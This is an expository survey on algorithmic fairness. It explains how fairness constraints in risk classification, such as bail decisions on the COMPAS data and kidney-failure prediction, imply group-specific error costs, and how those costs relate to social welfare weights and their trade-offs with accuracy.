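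The 384 Black defendants who avoid a needless detention benefit. The main harm is to the victims of the other 384, and the slides contain no information about those victims. If each group has its own threshold, white defendants are no more likely to be detained than before, but they face a stricter standard than Black defendants. At φ_1 = 1.5, a court would detain a white defendant with a 55% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk.

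Most coefficients in the LASSO apply to everybody, so putting extra weight on Black defendants who didn't reoffend can change the coefficients for theft or assault. That also changes the scores of white defendants with those charges.

The weight needed to close a gap also depends on the learning algorithm. In the 2020 version's simulation, Babii and colleagues found that boosting needed larger weights than logistic regression to equalise errors. Their false-positive plots cover weights up to 2 for logistic regression and up to 50 for boosting. So a planner who adjusts the weight until the rates match can't simply treat that weight as a judgement of how bad a needless detention is.

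### Other ways to change the gap

A court can also equalise false positives without changing how the model is trained. In *Balancing False Positives*, Wheeler uses a model's predicted probabilities on recidivism data to sort the defendants of each race from highest to lowest risk. He then calculates the running false positive rate down each list and uses it to choose a separate threshold for each group. This is a plug-in rule whose thresholds come from a target rate rather than stated costs.

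At each threshold, Wheeler's code divides the number of false positives by the number of people a court would flag. The result is one minus the positive predictive value, which differs from both ProPublica's false-positive rate and the measure in the 2021 simulation. In the simplified example above, equalising Wheeler's rate would require a lower false-positive cost for Black defendants, while equalising ProPublica's would require a higher one.

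The size of the gap also depends on the model's inputs. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, used separate case data on pretrial defendants in Broward County from 2013 to 2016. Adding information about defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved the predictions but substantially widened the gaps in risk scores and false-positive rates by race and economic status.

Rambachan and colleagues argue that a planner should keep even a slightly useful variable and correct the decisions by adjusting the thresholds. That works if the court can set a different threshold for each group. If it has to use one threshold for everyone, leaving out the neighbourhood data would narrow the gap while barely reducing accuracy.

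## Is a fairness constraint a set of group-specific costs in disguise?

A court can require nearly equal false-positive rates for two groups without stating how bad a needless detention is. But the best classifier that meets the requirement also minimises a weighted count of errors. The requirement therefore implies values for the group-specific error costs φ_g and ψ_g, even if nobody at the court chose them.

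### From a permitted gap to a cost per error

Suppose the court wants the lowest expected loss, on condition that group 1's false-positive rate exceeds group 0's by at most δ. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the gap and to minimise

expected loss + λ(FPR_1 − FPR_0).

If the unconstrained classifier already keeps the gap within δ, the right penalty on the gap is zero. Otherwise, it is the penalty that shrinks the gap to δ.

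Let F_g be the share of the whole population who are false positives in group g. Let q_g be the share who belong to group g and lack the outcome, so that FPR_g = F_g/q_g. The terms that involve false positives then add up to

(φ_1 + λ/q_1)F_1 + (φ_0 − λ/q_0)F_0.

The penalty on the gap raises φ_1 by λ/q_1 and lowers φ_0 by λ/q_0. Suppose all four error costs start at 1, q_1 is 0.1, q_0 is 0.4 and λ is 0.05. Then φ_1 becomes 1 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.5, and φ_0 becomes 1 − 0.05/0.4 = 0.875. The detention threshold rises from 50% to 60% for group 1 and falls to about 47% for group 0. Group 1's cost changes more because the group is smaller, so each needless detention changes its rate more.

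The multiplier λ also measures how quickly the average loss rises as the permitted gap narrows. When λ is 0.05, narrowing the gap by one more percentage point adds about 0.0005 to the average loss, or about 50 errors per 100,000 people.

A limit on the gap in false-negative rates likewise changes ψ_g, raising the cost of a missed reoffender in the group with the higher rate and lowering it in the other. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups, so it needs two multipliers and changes all four costs.

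### Equal selection rates and equal accuracy

Demographic parity requires the court to flag the same share of each group. If p_g is group g's share of the population, a price λ on the gap adds λ/p_1 to the loss from every flag in group 1 and takes λ/p_0 off the loss from every flag in group 0. These amounts attach to the decision itself, so they apply even when the flag is correct. In group 1, the extra loss from a needless flag rises by λ/p_1 and the extra loss from a missed case falls by the same amount. The thresholds are

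c_1 = (φ_1 + λ/p_1) / (φ_1 + ψ_1) and c_0 = (φ_0 − λ/p_0) / (φ_0 + ψ_0).

If λ stays at 0.05, all four costs stay at 1, and group 1 is a quarter of the population, each flag adds 0.2 to the loss in group 1 and subtracts about 0.07 in group 0. The thresholds are 60% and 47%, the same as under the limit on false-positive rates. From the decisions, an observer can infer only the ratio of the two extra losses from deciding wrongly, which is 1.5 for group 1 in both cases. The observer can't tell whether the court considers needless detentions in group 1 especially bad or objects to detaining members of that group at all, including those who would reoffend.

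Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that a gap in selection rates is a kind of classification error. Suppose a classifier flags 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and someone guesses that everyone flagged is in group 1 and everyone else is in group 0. The guess is wrong for 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, an average of 40%. The gap, 0.2, equals one minus twice that average. Narrowing the gap therefore means making the flag a worse clue to group membership, which is also the aim of the objective Song and colleagues studied.

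Menon and Williamson found a similar correspondence for ratios, such as the American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. In hiring, a penalty λ for breaking that rule rewards the employer by λ/p_1 for each hire from the disadvantaged group and penalizes it by 0.8λ/p_0 for each hire from the other.

Requiring equal error rates works differently. A penalty λ on the gap between the rates adds λ/p_1 to both φ_1 and ψ_1, and subtracts λ/p_0 from both φ_0 and ψ_0. If both errors cost the same initially, both thresholds stay at 50%, for the same reason that a group welfare weight cancels. The thresholds don't change until λ reaches p_0, when errors about group 0 cost nothing. Since the classifier already makes as few errors as it can in each group, the court can equalise the rates only by making worse decisions about the group with fewer errors. *Bayes-Optimal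 Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives a formula for this criterion that leads to the same conclusion when the classifier can use group membership.

### Finding the right multiplier

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a general method on this correspondence. The method replaces one constrained problem with a series of ordinary cost-sensitive ones. In each round, a program turns the current multipliers into costs, gives the weighted examples to a standard learner, and adjusts the multipliers according to the remaining fairness gaps. The learner doesn't need the definition of fairness or anyone's group as input.

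The result is a randomised classifier, which chooses at random among several rules. Suppose the permitted gap is 5 points, and a tiny change in λ moves the best rule from one with a gap of 12 to one with a gap of 2. Using the first rule for 30% of cases and the second for 70% meets the limit, with an average gap of exactly 5. The drawback is that chance decides the outcome for some defendants.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, worked out the best thresholds explicitly and used them in a simpler algorithm. For a limit δ on the gap in false-positive rates, it works like this:

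1. Train without a constraint and measure the gap. If it is within δ, stop.
2. Choose a trial value of λ, estimate q_1 and q_0 from the data, and calculate each group's threshold c_g.
3. Train a cost-sensitive learner on each group, with a false-positive cost of c_g and a false-negative cost of 1 − c_g.
4. Measure the gap again. Raise λ if the gap is too wide and lower it if the gap is narrower than necessary, halving the search interval each time.

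With λ at 0.05 in the first example, step 3 uses costs of 0.60 and 0.40 for group 1, and about 0.47 and 0.53 for group 0. These have the same ratios as 1.5 to 1 and 0.875 to 1, so they lead to the same decisions. The search works because the gap under the best thresholds never grows as λ rises, as Zeng and colleagues proved. The steps above correct an error in the paper's printed pseudocode, which moves the wrong end of the search interval and would push λ back towards zero while the gap is still too wide.

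Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data for which they knew the best achievable accuracy. They trained logistic regressions on 10,000 cases and tested them on 5,000.

| Permitted gap in false-positive rates | Average gap achieved | Accuracy achieved | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 29.6 | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| 20 points | 19.9 | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| 10 points | 9.9 | 75.0% | 75.1% |
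| 0 points | 2.0 | 74.3% | 74.3% |

A plug-in rule with the same thresholds gave almost identical results, as theory predicts when the risk model has the right form.

The limit on the gap in selection rates was harder to meet on real data. On census records, a neural network trained with the weights had an average gap of 3.6 points when the limit was 4, and 7.9 when it was 8. On the COMPAS records, the average gap was 8.7 points when the limit was 6. A court that relied on the weighted version would often have exceeded its own limit, although Zeng and colleagues write that their methods control the gap as desired.

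Yang and colleagues extended the approach to several characteristics at once. Equal treatment of men and women, and of Black and white defendants, doesn't guarantee equal treatment of Black women, so they give each combination of characteristics its own multiplier. For equal selection rates, *Fair Regression* (2019) converts the multipliers to costs by comparing each group with the whole population. The cost of a flag in group g rises by λ_g/p_g minus the sum of all the multipliers. Small groups make the implied costs extreme. If a group is 2% of the population and has the only nonzero multiplier, a λ of 0.05 adds 2.45 to the cost of each flag. With error costs of 1, the court would then flag nobody in that group.

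In most comparisons on census and COMPAS data, Yang and colleagues achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than Agarwal and colleagues' reduction did. Yang and colleagues' weighted training often did better than their plug-in rule, most clearly on COMPAS, the smaller data set. This is some evidence for weighting when data are scarce.

### The implied costs change with the population

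The same constraint can imply different costs in two counties that hold the same views about detention. In the invented example, Black defendants' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 75% and everyone else's between 0 and 60%. All four error costs start at 1, and the court requires equal false-positive rates at the lowest possible loss. The table shows what happens if only the Black share of defendants changes.

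| | Half of defendants are Black | A fifth are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Implied φ_1 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| Implied φ_0 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Threshold for Black defendants | 54% | 57% |
| Threshold for everyone else | 46% | 48% |
| False-positive rate in both groups | 16% | 13% |

In the second county, needlessly detaining a Black defendant seems to have become worse, although neither the defendants' risks nor anyone's opinions have changed. When the group is small, the court can close the gap with less total loss by changing decisions about the group's few members than about everyone else. If the two groups' risks became identical, the gap would disappear and both costs would return to 1.

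A planner can fix the penalty weight λ instead of the gap. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend this choice in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. They point out that every penalty has a matching constraint with the same solution, but that the two express different policies: a constraint sets the most unfairness the planner will accept, whereas a penalty sets how much accuracy the planner will give up for fairness. Even when λ is fixed, the cost assigned to a single error changes with q_g, because λ is divided by q_g. If q_1 falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the first example, φ_1 rises from 1.5 to 2. A planner who wants a needless detention to count the same everywhere has to set φ_1 directly.

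### What the implied costs tell a policymaker

Calculating the implied costs can reveal consequences that a constraint hides. Equalizing false-positive rates at the lowest total cost lowers φ_0, even though the constraint sounds like a protection for the group with the higher rate. In the county where half of defendants are Black, the false-positive rate falls from 20% to 16% for Black defendants and rises from 11% to 16% for everyone else. By adopting the constraint, a legislature may have made needless detentions of white defendants count for less, which it would never have voted to do directly.

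The planner could instead keep φ_0 fixed and raise only φ_1, as Babii and colleagues do in their slides. Everyone else's false-positive rate then stays at 11%, but equality adds about 0.6 errors per 100 defendants, compared with 0.25 when both costs change. Which option is better depends on who should bear the burden, and under a constraint the optimiser makes that choice.

The implied costs can also show whether a constraint is too strict. If a permitted gap of 2 points implies that a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender, the court would release people with a 90% risk of reoffending. Officials who reject that ratio have a reason to allow a wider gap, or to ask why the data produce such a large gap.

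*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes using costs and constraints together. The court states a loss α for false negatives and β for false positives. It then minimises the weighted error while keeping the groups' false-negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other, such as 5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues argue that allowing a tolerance, rather than requiring exact equality, makes a solution easier to find and allows higher accuracy. They also expect the public to trust an algorithm more if its designers can justify the ratio of α to β. White defendants have the higher false-negative rate in ProPublica's counts, so a 5-point tolerance would raise the implied ψ for them and lower it for Black defendants.

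The proposal's formulas need two repairs. The final version leaves out false positives, so a court could get a perfect score by detaining everybody, because no group would then have any false negatives and there would be no gap between groups.

With the false positives put back, the other problem is that the objective contains group-specific costs even before anyone adds the tolerance, because it multiplies each group's error rates by the group's share of the population. A missed reoffender therefore costs α divided by the group's base rate, and a needless detention costs β divided by one minus the base rate. If α and β are equal, each group's threshold is its own base rate, which is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's counts. Counting errors instead of adding up rates would keep the costs the same for both groups.

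Wu and colleagues object that designers often know which group will end up on the worse side of the gap that a tolerance allows. In lending, a 5-point tolerance could leave Black applicants with the higher rate of wrongful refusals, and deliberately reversing the gap would invite a legal challenge.

### How much accuracy a constraint costs

In the simulation by Zeng and colleagues, narrowing the permitted gap from 30 points to 20 reduced the best possible accuracy by 0.2 points. Narrowing it to 10 reduced accuracy by another 0.5 points, and closing it completely by another 0.8. They proved that, for this kind of constraint, each equal step reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before, so most of the improvement may require only a small loss of accuracy even when exact equality requires a large one.

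Group size also affects the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In simulations by Nakamoto and colleagues, a penalty reduced the average gap in true-positive rates by 8 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points when all the groups were of moderate size. When all the groups were small, the gap and accuracy both fell by 7 points.

Nakamoto and colleagues then tried to predict which of 67,901 high-risk American patients with kidney disease would develop kidney failure. A flag is a benefit here because it can lead to earlier treatment, so they penalised low true-positive rates among Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. With a λ of 0.1, the training weight of a Black patient who develops kidney failure would rise from 1 to about 2.4, while that of a white patient with the same outcome would fall to about 0.6.

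| Method | Accuracy | Share of cases caught | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 7 points |
| Penalty, best version | 95% | 39% | 1 point |
| Reduction, looser limit | 96% | 14% | 0 points |
| Reduction, stricter limit | 95% | 4% | 3 points |
| Reduction, grid search | 40% | 83% | 2 points |

The penalty barely reduced the model's performance, although a 10-point gap remained for Asian patients, the smallest group. Accuracy is not very informative here, since a model that flagged nobody would be right 96% of the time.

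The comparison with the reduction may not be fair. Nakamoto and colleagues flagged patients in their own models when predicted risk exceeded 15%, which treats a missed case as almost six times as bad as a needless flag. They ran the reduction with the software's default settings, which probably weight both errors equally. If so, the reduction caught low shares of cases partly because its costs were wrong. Anyone who adds a fairness constraint still has to choose φ and ψ.

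Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, measured how much accuracy is lost on the COMPAS records when selection rates are made nearly equal. They used the same kind of grid search, which trains many models with different multipliers. Compared with the most accurate model, the one with almost no gap in selection rates lost 30.93% in accuracy for Black defendants and 4.51% for everyone else. Accuracy here probably means agreement with COMPAS's own high-risk label, because the researchers used a second data set to find out who had reoffended.

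On that second data set, they report that false negatives almost disappeared while false positives rose. They also conclude that low-risk people became extremely unlikely to get a high-risk prediction, which makes sense only if the names of the two errors are the wrong way round. With the names switched, the counts are:

| | Needless flags | Missed reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, most accurate model | 63 | 107 |
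| Black defendants, equal selection rates | 2 | 250 |
| Everyone else, most accurate model | 27 | 124 |
| Everyone else, equal selection rates | 1 | 171 |

On this reading, the constrained model avoids 87 needless flags but misses 190 more reoffenders. A planner should prefer it only if a needless flag is at least 2.2 times as bad as a missed reoffender. In the estimates that Chouldechova cited, a missed reoffender is worse than a needless flag.

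But these counts exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by equalising selection rates. The most accurate way to equalise them is to flag fewer Black defendants and more of everyone else, so needless flags among everyone else should have risen, but they fell from 27 to 1. The grid search seems to have closed the gap by flagging hardly anybody. In the kidney study it apparently had the opposite problem and flagged most patients. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say the loss is overstated, but because an arrest is a biased measure of reoffending.

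An analyst who wants to separate the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint from the accuracy lost to a flawed algorithm needs to know the best trade-off any classifier could achieve. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate this trade-off in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, using only each person's risk and group. For each value of λ, they calculate the groups' thresholds and add up the expected errors. For example, someone in group 1 with a risk of 55% is classified as positive if the threshold is 50%, which adds an expected error of 0.45, and as negative if it is 60%, which adds 0.55. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole curve. The search is short because λ has a known upper limit. For equal selection rates, λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population.

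On artificial and census data, this curve had lower error at each level of unfairness than nearly all the algorithms Sharma and colleagues compared it with. They attribute the exceptions to a method that optimises a different bound. A court could plot its own classifier against the curve to see how much of the lost accuracy a better algorithm would recover. But the curve depends on good risk estimates, and the guarantees for the estimated thresholds assume that the analyst knows each person's true risk.

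## How does cost weighting relate to social welfare?

A curve of accuracy against fairness leaves out how much each decision helps or harms people. Economists compare policies by that effect, using a social welfare function, which is a formula that turns everyone's wellbeing into one number. The most common form is a weighted sum,

W = Σ v_i u_i,

where u_i is person i's wellbeing and v_i is the weight the planner gives it. Equal weights produce the utilitarian total of Jeremy Bentham, in which a gain counts the same whoever receives it. At the other extreme, the rule that economists name after John Rawls puts all the weight on whoever is worst off.

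Ordinary training fits this form too. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that maximising accuracy amounts to maximising a welfare function in which everyone has the same weight and gets one unit of wellbeing from a correct prediction. That may reasonably describe patients who want a correct diagnosis. It doesn't fit bail, because a defendant who would reoffend also prefers to go free. Detaining this defendant is the correct decision in the loss table, but the benefit goes to somebody else.

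### From welfare weights to error costs

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) starts from welfare weights instead of a welfare function. A person's weight is the value society places on giving that person one more dollar. A small, revenue-neutral tax reform is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can depend on facts that don't affect wellbeing, such as whether someone grew up poor, and can ignore facts that do, such as a taste for leisure that society doesn't want to subsidise.

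A planner can build error costs in the same way. Suppose two months in jail harm a defendant as much as losing $10,000 and cost taxpayers another $4,000, and a new crime harms its victim by $42,000. The false-positive cost φ is then $14,000. Releasing a reoffender harms the victim by $42,000 but avoids the $14,000 cost of jail, so the false-negative cost ψ is $28,000. The threshold for detention is therefore 14/(14 + 28), or 33%.

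If defendants are mostly poor, the planner may give each dollar of harm to them a weight of 2. This raises φ to $24,000 and lowers ψ to $18,000, so the threshold rises to 57%. If the victims are equally poor and also get a weight of 2, the threshold is 24/84, or 29%. This is lower than the unweighted threshold because everything except the taxpayers' share has doubled.

With costs like these, minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising welfare, since welfare equals a constant minus the loss. This holds only if the costs include the harm to everyone a decision affects and measure it in a unit that is comparable across people. If that unit is willingness to pay, the weights have to correct for wealth, because a rich victim would pay more than a poor defendant to avoid an equally bad experience. The decision about one person also must not change the harm from a decision about another,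 as it would if needless detentions made a whole neighbourhood stop reporting crimes. The weights themselves have to stay fixed whatever the classifier does.

Saez and Stantcheva's weights need not stay fixed, and this can lead to contradictions. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that such weights rank some policies in a circle unless they have an essentially utilitarian form. One of Saez and Stantcheva's options is a weight that rises with the tax a person pays. Here is a simplified version of what can go wrong:

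1. Ann pays more tax than Ben, so her weight is 2 and his is 1. A reform that gives Ann 4 and takes 5 from Ben is an improvement, by 8 to 5.
2. Another reform changes what each of them earns and pays, so that Ben now has the larger tax bill, but leaves both as well off as before. Ben's weight is now 2 and Ann's is 1.
3. A reform that gives Ben 5 and takes 4 from Ann is an improvement, by 10 to 4.
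4. A last reform restores the original tax bills and again leaves both as well off as before.

Two steps were improvements and none made anything worse, yet Ann and Ben are back where they started. Error costs that a planner fixes in advance can't produce such a cycle, because they give every classifier a single total loss. A cycle might occur if the planner kept revising the costs in response to the classifier's results, using some standard other than wellbeing.

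### Giving more weight to the group that is behind

Some planners do want the weights to respond to results, so that a group counts for more the further it falls behind. They can do this consistently with a welfare function of the form

W = Σ p_g S(U_g),

where p_g is group g's share of the population, U_g is its average wellbeing, and S is a concave function, which rises more and more slowly. The weight on a small gain for group g is the slope of S at U_g, so it is larger for a group with lower wellbeing.

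Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, derive this form from the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which someone chooses how to arrange society before learning who they will be. A person who dislikes risk would choose a society with wellbeing levels of 2 and 2 over one with levels of 1 and 3. The square root produces the same ranking, since the average of S is 1.41 for 2 and 2 but 1.37 for 1 and 3. As the dislike of risk grows without limit, only the worst-off group matters.

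Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, and all 200 patients need a treatment that only 100 can receive. Without treatment, each patient's wellbeing is 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Treatment adds 3 for a patient in group 0 but only 2 for a patient in group 1, perhaps because doctors diagnose patients in group 1 later.

| Welfare function | Places for group 0 | Places for group 1 | Wellbeing, group 0 | Wellbeing, group 1 | Average |
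|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights | 100 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Square root | 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Worst-off group only | 0 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Everyone who goes untreated is a false negative, with a cost of 3v_0 in group 0 and 2v_1 in group 1. Under fixed weights, all the places go to group 0 if v_1 is less than 1.5 times v_0, and all go to group 1 if v_1 is more than 1.5 times v_0. At exactly 1.5, every split is equally good, so no fixed weights make the even split the only best choice. Under the square root, v_1 is 2.4 times v_0 when group 0 has all the places. The planner therefore moves places to group 1, which lowers v_1 as group 1 catches up, and stops when v_1 is 1.5 times v_0.

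Minimax training applies the worst-off rule to classifiers. It minimizes the highest group loss, typically by raising the training weights of whichever group currently has the highest loss. That group may not be the worst off in any wider sense, since its outcomes may just be harder to predict.

The choice of welfare function matters here because the groups compete for places. If the planner could decide about each group separately and had no quota, a concave function would lead to the same decisions as equal weights, for the same reason that a fixed group weight cancels. Those decisions would also be optimal under the worst-off rule, but so would worse decisions about the better-off group, since they don't affect the minimum.

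### Recovering the weights from the decisions

An observer can also work backwards from decisions to weights. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, do this for a classifier that hands out something desirable, such as loans. They treat the number of approvals as a budget and look for weights under which a planner with the same budget would approve the same people. Their solution is

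v_i = k/m_i,

where m_i is how much person i gains from approval and k is a constant. Suppose two applicants are equally close to the cutoff, and a loan would add 4 units to the poorer one's wellbeing and 1 unit to the richer one's. Treating them alike then makes sense only if the richer applicant's wellbeing counts four times as much.

Taken literally, the formula makes the weighted gain v_i m_i the same for everybody, so the planner would be equally happy approving any other set of people of the same size. We can infer from yes-or-no decisions only that each approved applicant's weighted gain is at least as large as each rejected applicant's. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018), avoids this problem by requiring the weighted gain to rise with the classifier's score. It also concludes that if a loan does less for people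 with higher incomes, the planner has to give them larger weights to justify the classifier's choices.

Suitable weights exist for any set of approvals, including those of a bank that seeks only profit, so they aren't evidence of what anyone intended. An observer can use them to work out what someone would have to believe to defend the decisions as good for society. The weights also depend on m_i, which the observer usually has to assume.

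### How a stricter constraint can leave both groups worse off

Hu and Chen also examined how each group's wellbeing, measured by the share of its members the classifier approves, changes as a fairness constraint becomes stricter. They trained a linear support vector machine. The constraint limited the covariance between group membership and an applicant's distance from the decision boundary, a common substitute for requiring equal approval rates.

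As the limit tightens, the line moves gradually, but approvals change only when it passes an applicant. Until then, the training loss rises while everyone's decision stays the same. Hu and Chen count this increase as a loss to the lender, although identical decisions would bring in identical profits. When the line passes someone, that person may lose an approval without anyone else gaining one. Hu and Chen proved that some tightenings leave both groups with fewer approvals. On the Adult data, a standard set of American census records, approvals for both men and women rose and fell as the limit tightened.

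A planner who always prefers the stricter classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that is better for everyone when one is available.

A limit on the gap between two groups doesn't rule out levelling down. If approval rates fall from 60% and 40% to 35% and 30%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, though both groups are approved less often. *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) gives a formula for the welfare weights behind a given goal. If two groups are equally large and the planner cares only about closing the gap between their average outcomes, the weight is 2 for each member of the group that is behind and −2 for everyone else, so harm to the better-off group counts as an improvement.

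Hu and Chen's result depends on using the same decision boundary for both groups. If each group has its own threshold, narrowing a gap in approval rates with the least added loss means raising one group's rate and lowering the other's, so the two rates can't both fall.

Even with separate thresholds, a constraint can hurt the people it should help, because approval rates don't measure wellbeing. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that common constraints equalise the groups' welfare only under particular assumptions about what people gain. Equal approval rates, for instance, equalise welfare if every loan is worth the same to every borrower. Suppose a bank approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, so a regulator who makes this assumption thinks B is worse off. If a loan is worth 1 to members of A and 2 to members of B, who have no other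 source of credit, average welfare is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. Equalising approvals at 45% lowers welfare in A, the worse-off group, to 0.45 and raises it in B to 0.9. Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that the constraint helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator is right about which group that is, even if the regulator doesn't know the exact values.

### Why no constraint is a welfare rule

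Liang and Lu ask whether someone behind the veil of ignorance could ever choose a fairness constraint as a general policy. In their example, a doctor must decide whom to treat knowing only each patient's group. The two groups are the same size, and a share δ of group 1 needs treatment, while the same share of group 0 does not. A patient's wellbeing is 1 if the doctor makes the right decision and 0 otherwise. The table uses δ = 80%.

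| Policy | Treated, group 0 | Treated, group 1 | Right decisions, group 0 | Right decisions, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for welfare | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Treat half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Treat no one | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The first policy is best for both groups, so any planner with a concave welfare function chooses it. But it violates equalised odds, the requirement that both error rates match across groups. Within a group, the doctor can't tell who needs treatment, so the only way to satisfy equalised odds is to treat the same share of each group. The last three policies do that, and each averages 50% correct decisions. Relaxing the constraint doesn't help much, because the best policy's treatment rates differ by 100 points between the groups, which violates any lower limit.

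A stronger dislike of inequality doesn't narrow the gap between the two approaches either. If the constrained doctor treats everyone, a utilitarian values the result as much as a society in which both groups have a wellbeing of 0.5. The equivalent level is 0.45 for a planner who uses the square root and 0.2 for one who considers only the worst-off group. All three planners value the unconstrained policy at 0.8.

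Liang and Lu's Proposition 1 generalises the example. It covers equalised odds, equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates and equal selection rates. For any of these constraints, any measure of accuracy and any concave welfare function, the constrained rule and the welfare rule make different decisions in some population. The only condition on wellbeing is that people do not all prefer the same decision. In bail decisions, this condition fails if the planner counts only the interests of defendants, who all prefer release, but holds if the planner also counts the interests of the victims of people who reoffend.

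This result is compatible with the finding that every binding constraint implies a set of error costs, because the implied costs change with the population. In the example, members of group 0 have a 20% chance of needing treatment. A welfare planner will treat everyone only if the threshold for group 0 is below 20%, which means that a missed patient in that group must be more than 4 times as bad as a needless treatment. If δ is 95%, the chance is 5% and the ratio has to be more than 19. Some costs reproduce the constrained decisions for any one population, but no single set of finite costs does so for every population, even if the costs differ by group. Whatever the finite costs are, a δ close enough to 100% makes it best to treat all of group 1 and none of group 0.

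The two approaches can still agree in some places. If 80% of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy all of these constraints. A legislature has to decide which should stay the same when the population changes, the permitted gap in rates or the judgement of how bad each error is.

Liang and Lu conclude that constraints need some other justification, not that they are misguided. They also propose a broader objective that includes both approaches, in which the planner maximises a function of accuracy minus a penalty for unfairness. This objective becomes a constraint if the penalty for breaking a rule is infinite, and the concave welfare function if the penalty equals the welfare lost because the groups' wellbeing differs from the average. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for a similar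 form on the basis of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In Kinney's view, anyone who cares about several measures of accuracy and fairness should assign a value to each result and add the values up with fixed weights. That excludes absolute constraints, which no gain in accuracy can offset, and leaves the choice of weights to moral argument.

### Consequences, parity and rights

Corbett-Davies, Goel and three coauthors go further in the 2023 version of the paper. They argue that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences and give up parity as a design principle. In one of their examples, a college wants both a well-prepared class and a diverse one. They prove that, for almost any population, several popular definitions of fairness lead to an admissions policy that is worse than some other available policy, however the college balances the two goals. One definition would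 force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

Their other example is diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everyone and testing is worthwhile for patients above a certain risk. If diabetes is more common in one group, equalising the rates of needless screening means skipping some patients who should be tested or testing others who shouldn't. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, likewise warn that popular constraints can leave all groups worse off.

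This argument is strong against anyone who defends a constraint as a way to help a disadvantaged group, but weaker against someone who values equal treatment for its own sake. Sher argues that taking values such as fairness seriously may mean accepting a policy that makes everyone slightly worse off, and that economists should therefore be prepared to give up the Pareto principle. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) criticises work on fair algorithms by judging consequences, but concedes that this approach is also difficult because outcomes are uncertain, people value them differently, and someone has to decide who counts and how much the distant future matters.

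Other critics reject the trade-off itself. They say that jailing a person who would not have reoffended wrongs that person, and that a lower total of harm does not make up for it. Philosophers call this a conflict between the right (what one ought to do) and the good (what makes outcomes better). Sher concedes that policy advice may have to follow principles about what is right instead of maximising anything.

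An absolute right against needless detention would make φ infinite and the threshold 100%. Since no prediction is certain, the court could never detain anyone on the basis of risk. A legislature that allows such detention has therefore accepted some needless detentions. It can still respect a weaker right by limiting the planner, for example by forbidding detention below 50% risk, and letting the planner minimise costs within that limit.

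Equal treatment can work as a limit in the same way. Someone who thinks it is unjust to give different groups different thresholds can insist on the same ratio of φ to ψ for everyone. Using the same ratio usually rules out the equal error rates that many fairness constraints require.

### Differences within groups and the power to choose

Kasy and Abebe object to both fairness constraints and group averages because they overlook inequality within groups. If everyone in one group has a wellbeing of 5, while half of another group has 0 and half has 10, both groups average 5. A planner who looks only at averages gives them the same weight. Taking the square root of each person's wellbeing before averaging gives 2.24 for the first group and 1.58 for the second. A planner can similarly adjust error costs by letting φ and ψ depend on income, health or family circumstances as well as group. The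 weights then match individual need more closely, but the planner needs more data and has to defend more numbers.

Kasy and Abebe argue that fairness constraints are also too narrow because they compare only the people the algorithm makes decisions about. An algorithm that treats groups unequally might reduce inequality in society as a whole if it compensates for an existing disadvantage. Constraints also leave the decision maker's goal unchallenged. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and hired everyone whose work was worth more than the wage would satisfy predictive parity by definition, however unequal the result. A welfare function can in principle avoid both problems, because it can cover the whole population and doesn't have to include the employer's profit.

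In practice, the decision maker often cares about profit too. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) give each person a profit score p and a welfare score w, and select those for whom (1 − α)p + αw is positive. The number α determines how much profit the firm gives up for welfare. Using data on roughly 40,000 YouTube videos, they found that this kind of rule could substantially raise average quality with almost no loss of user engagement.

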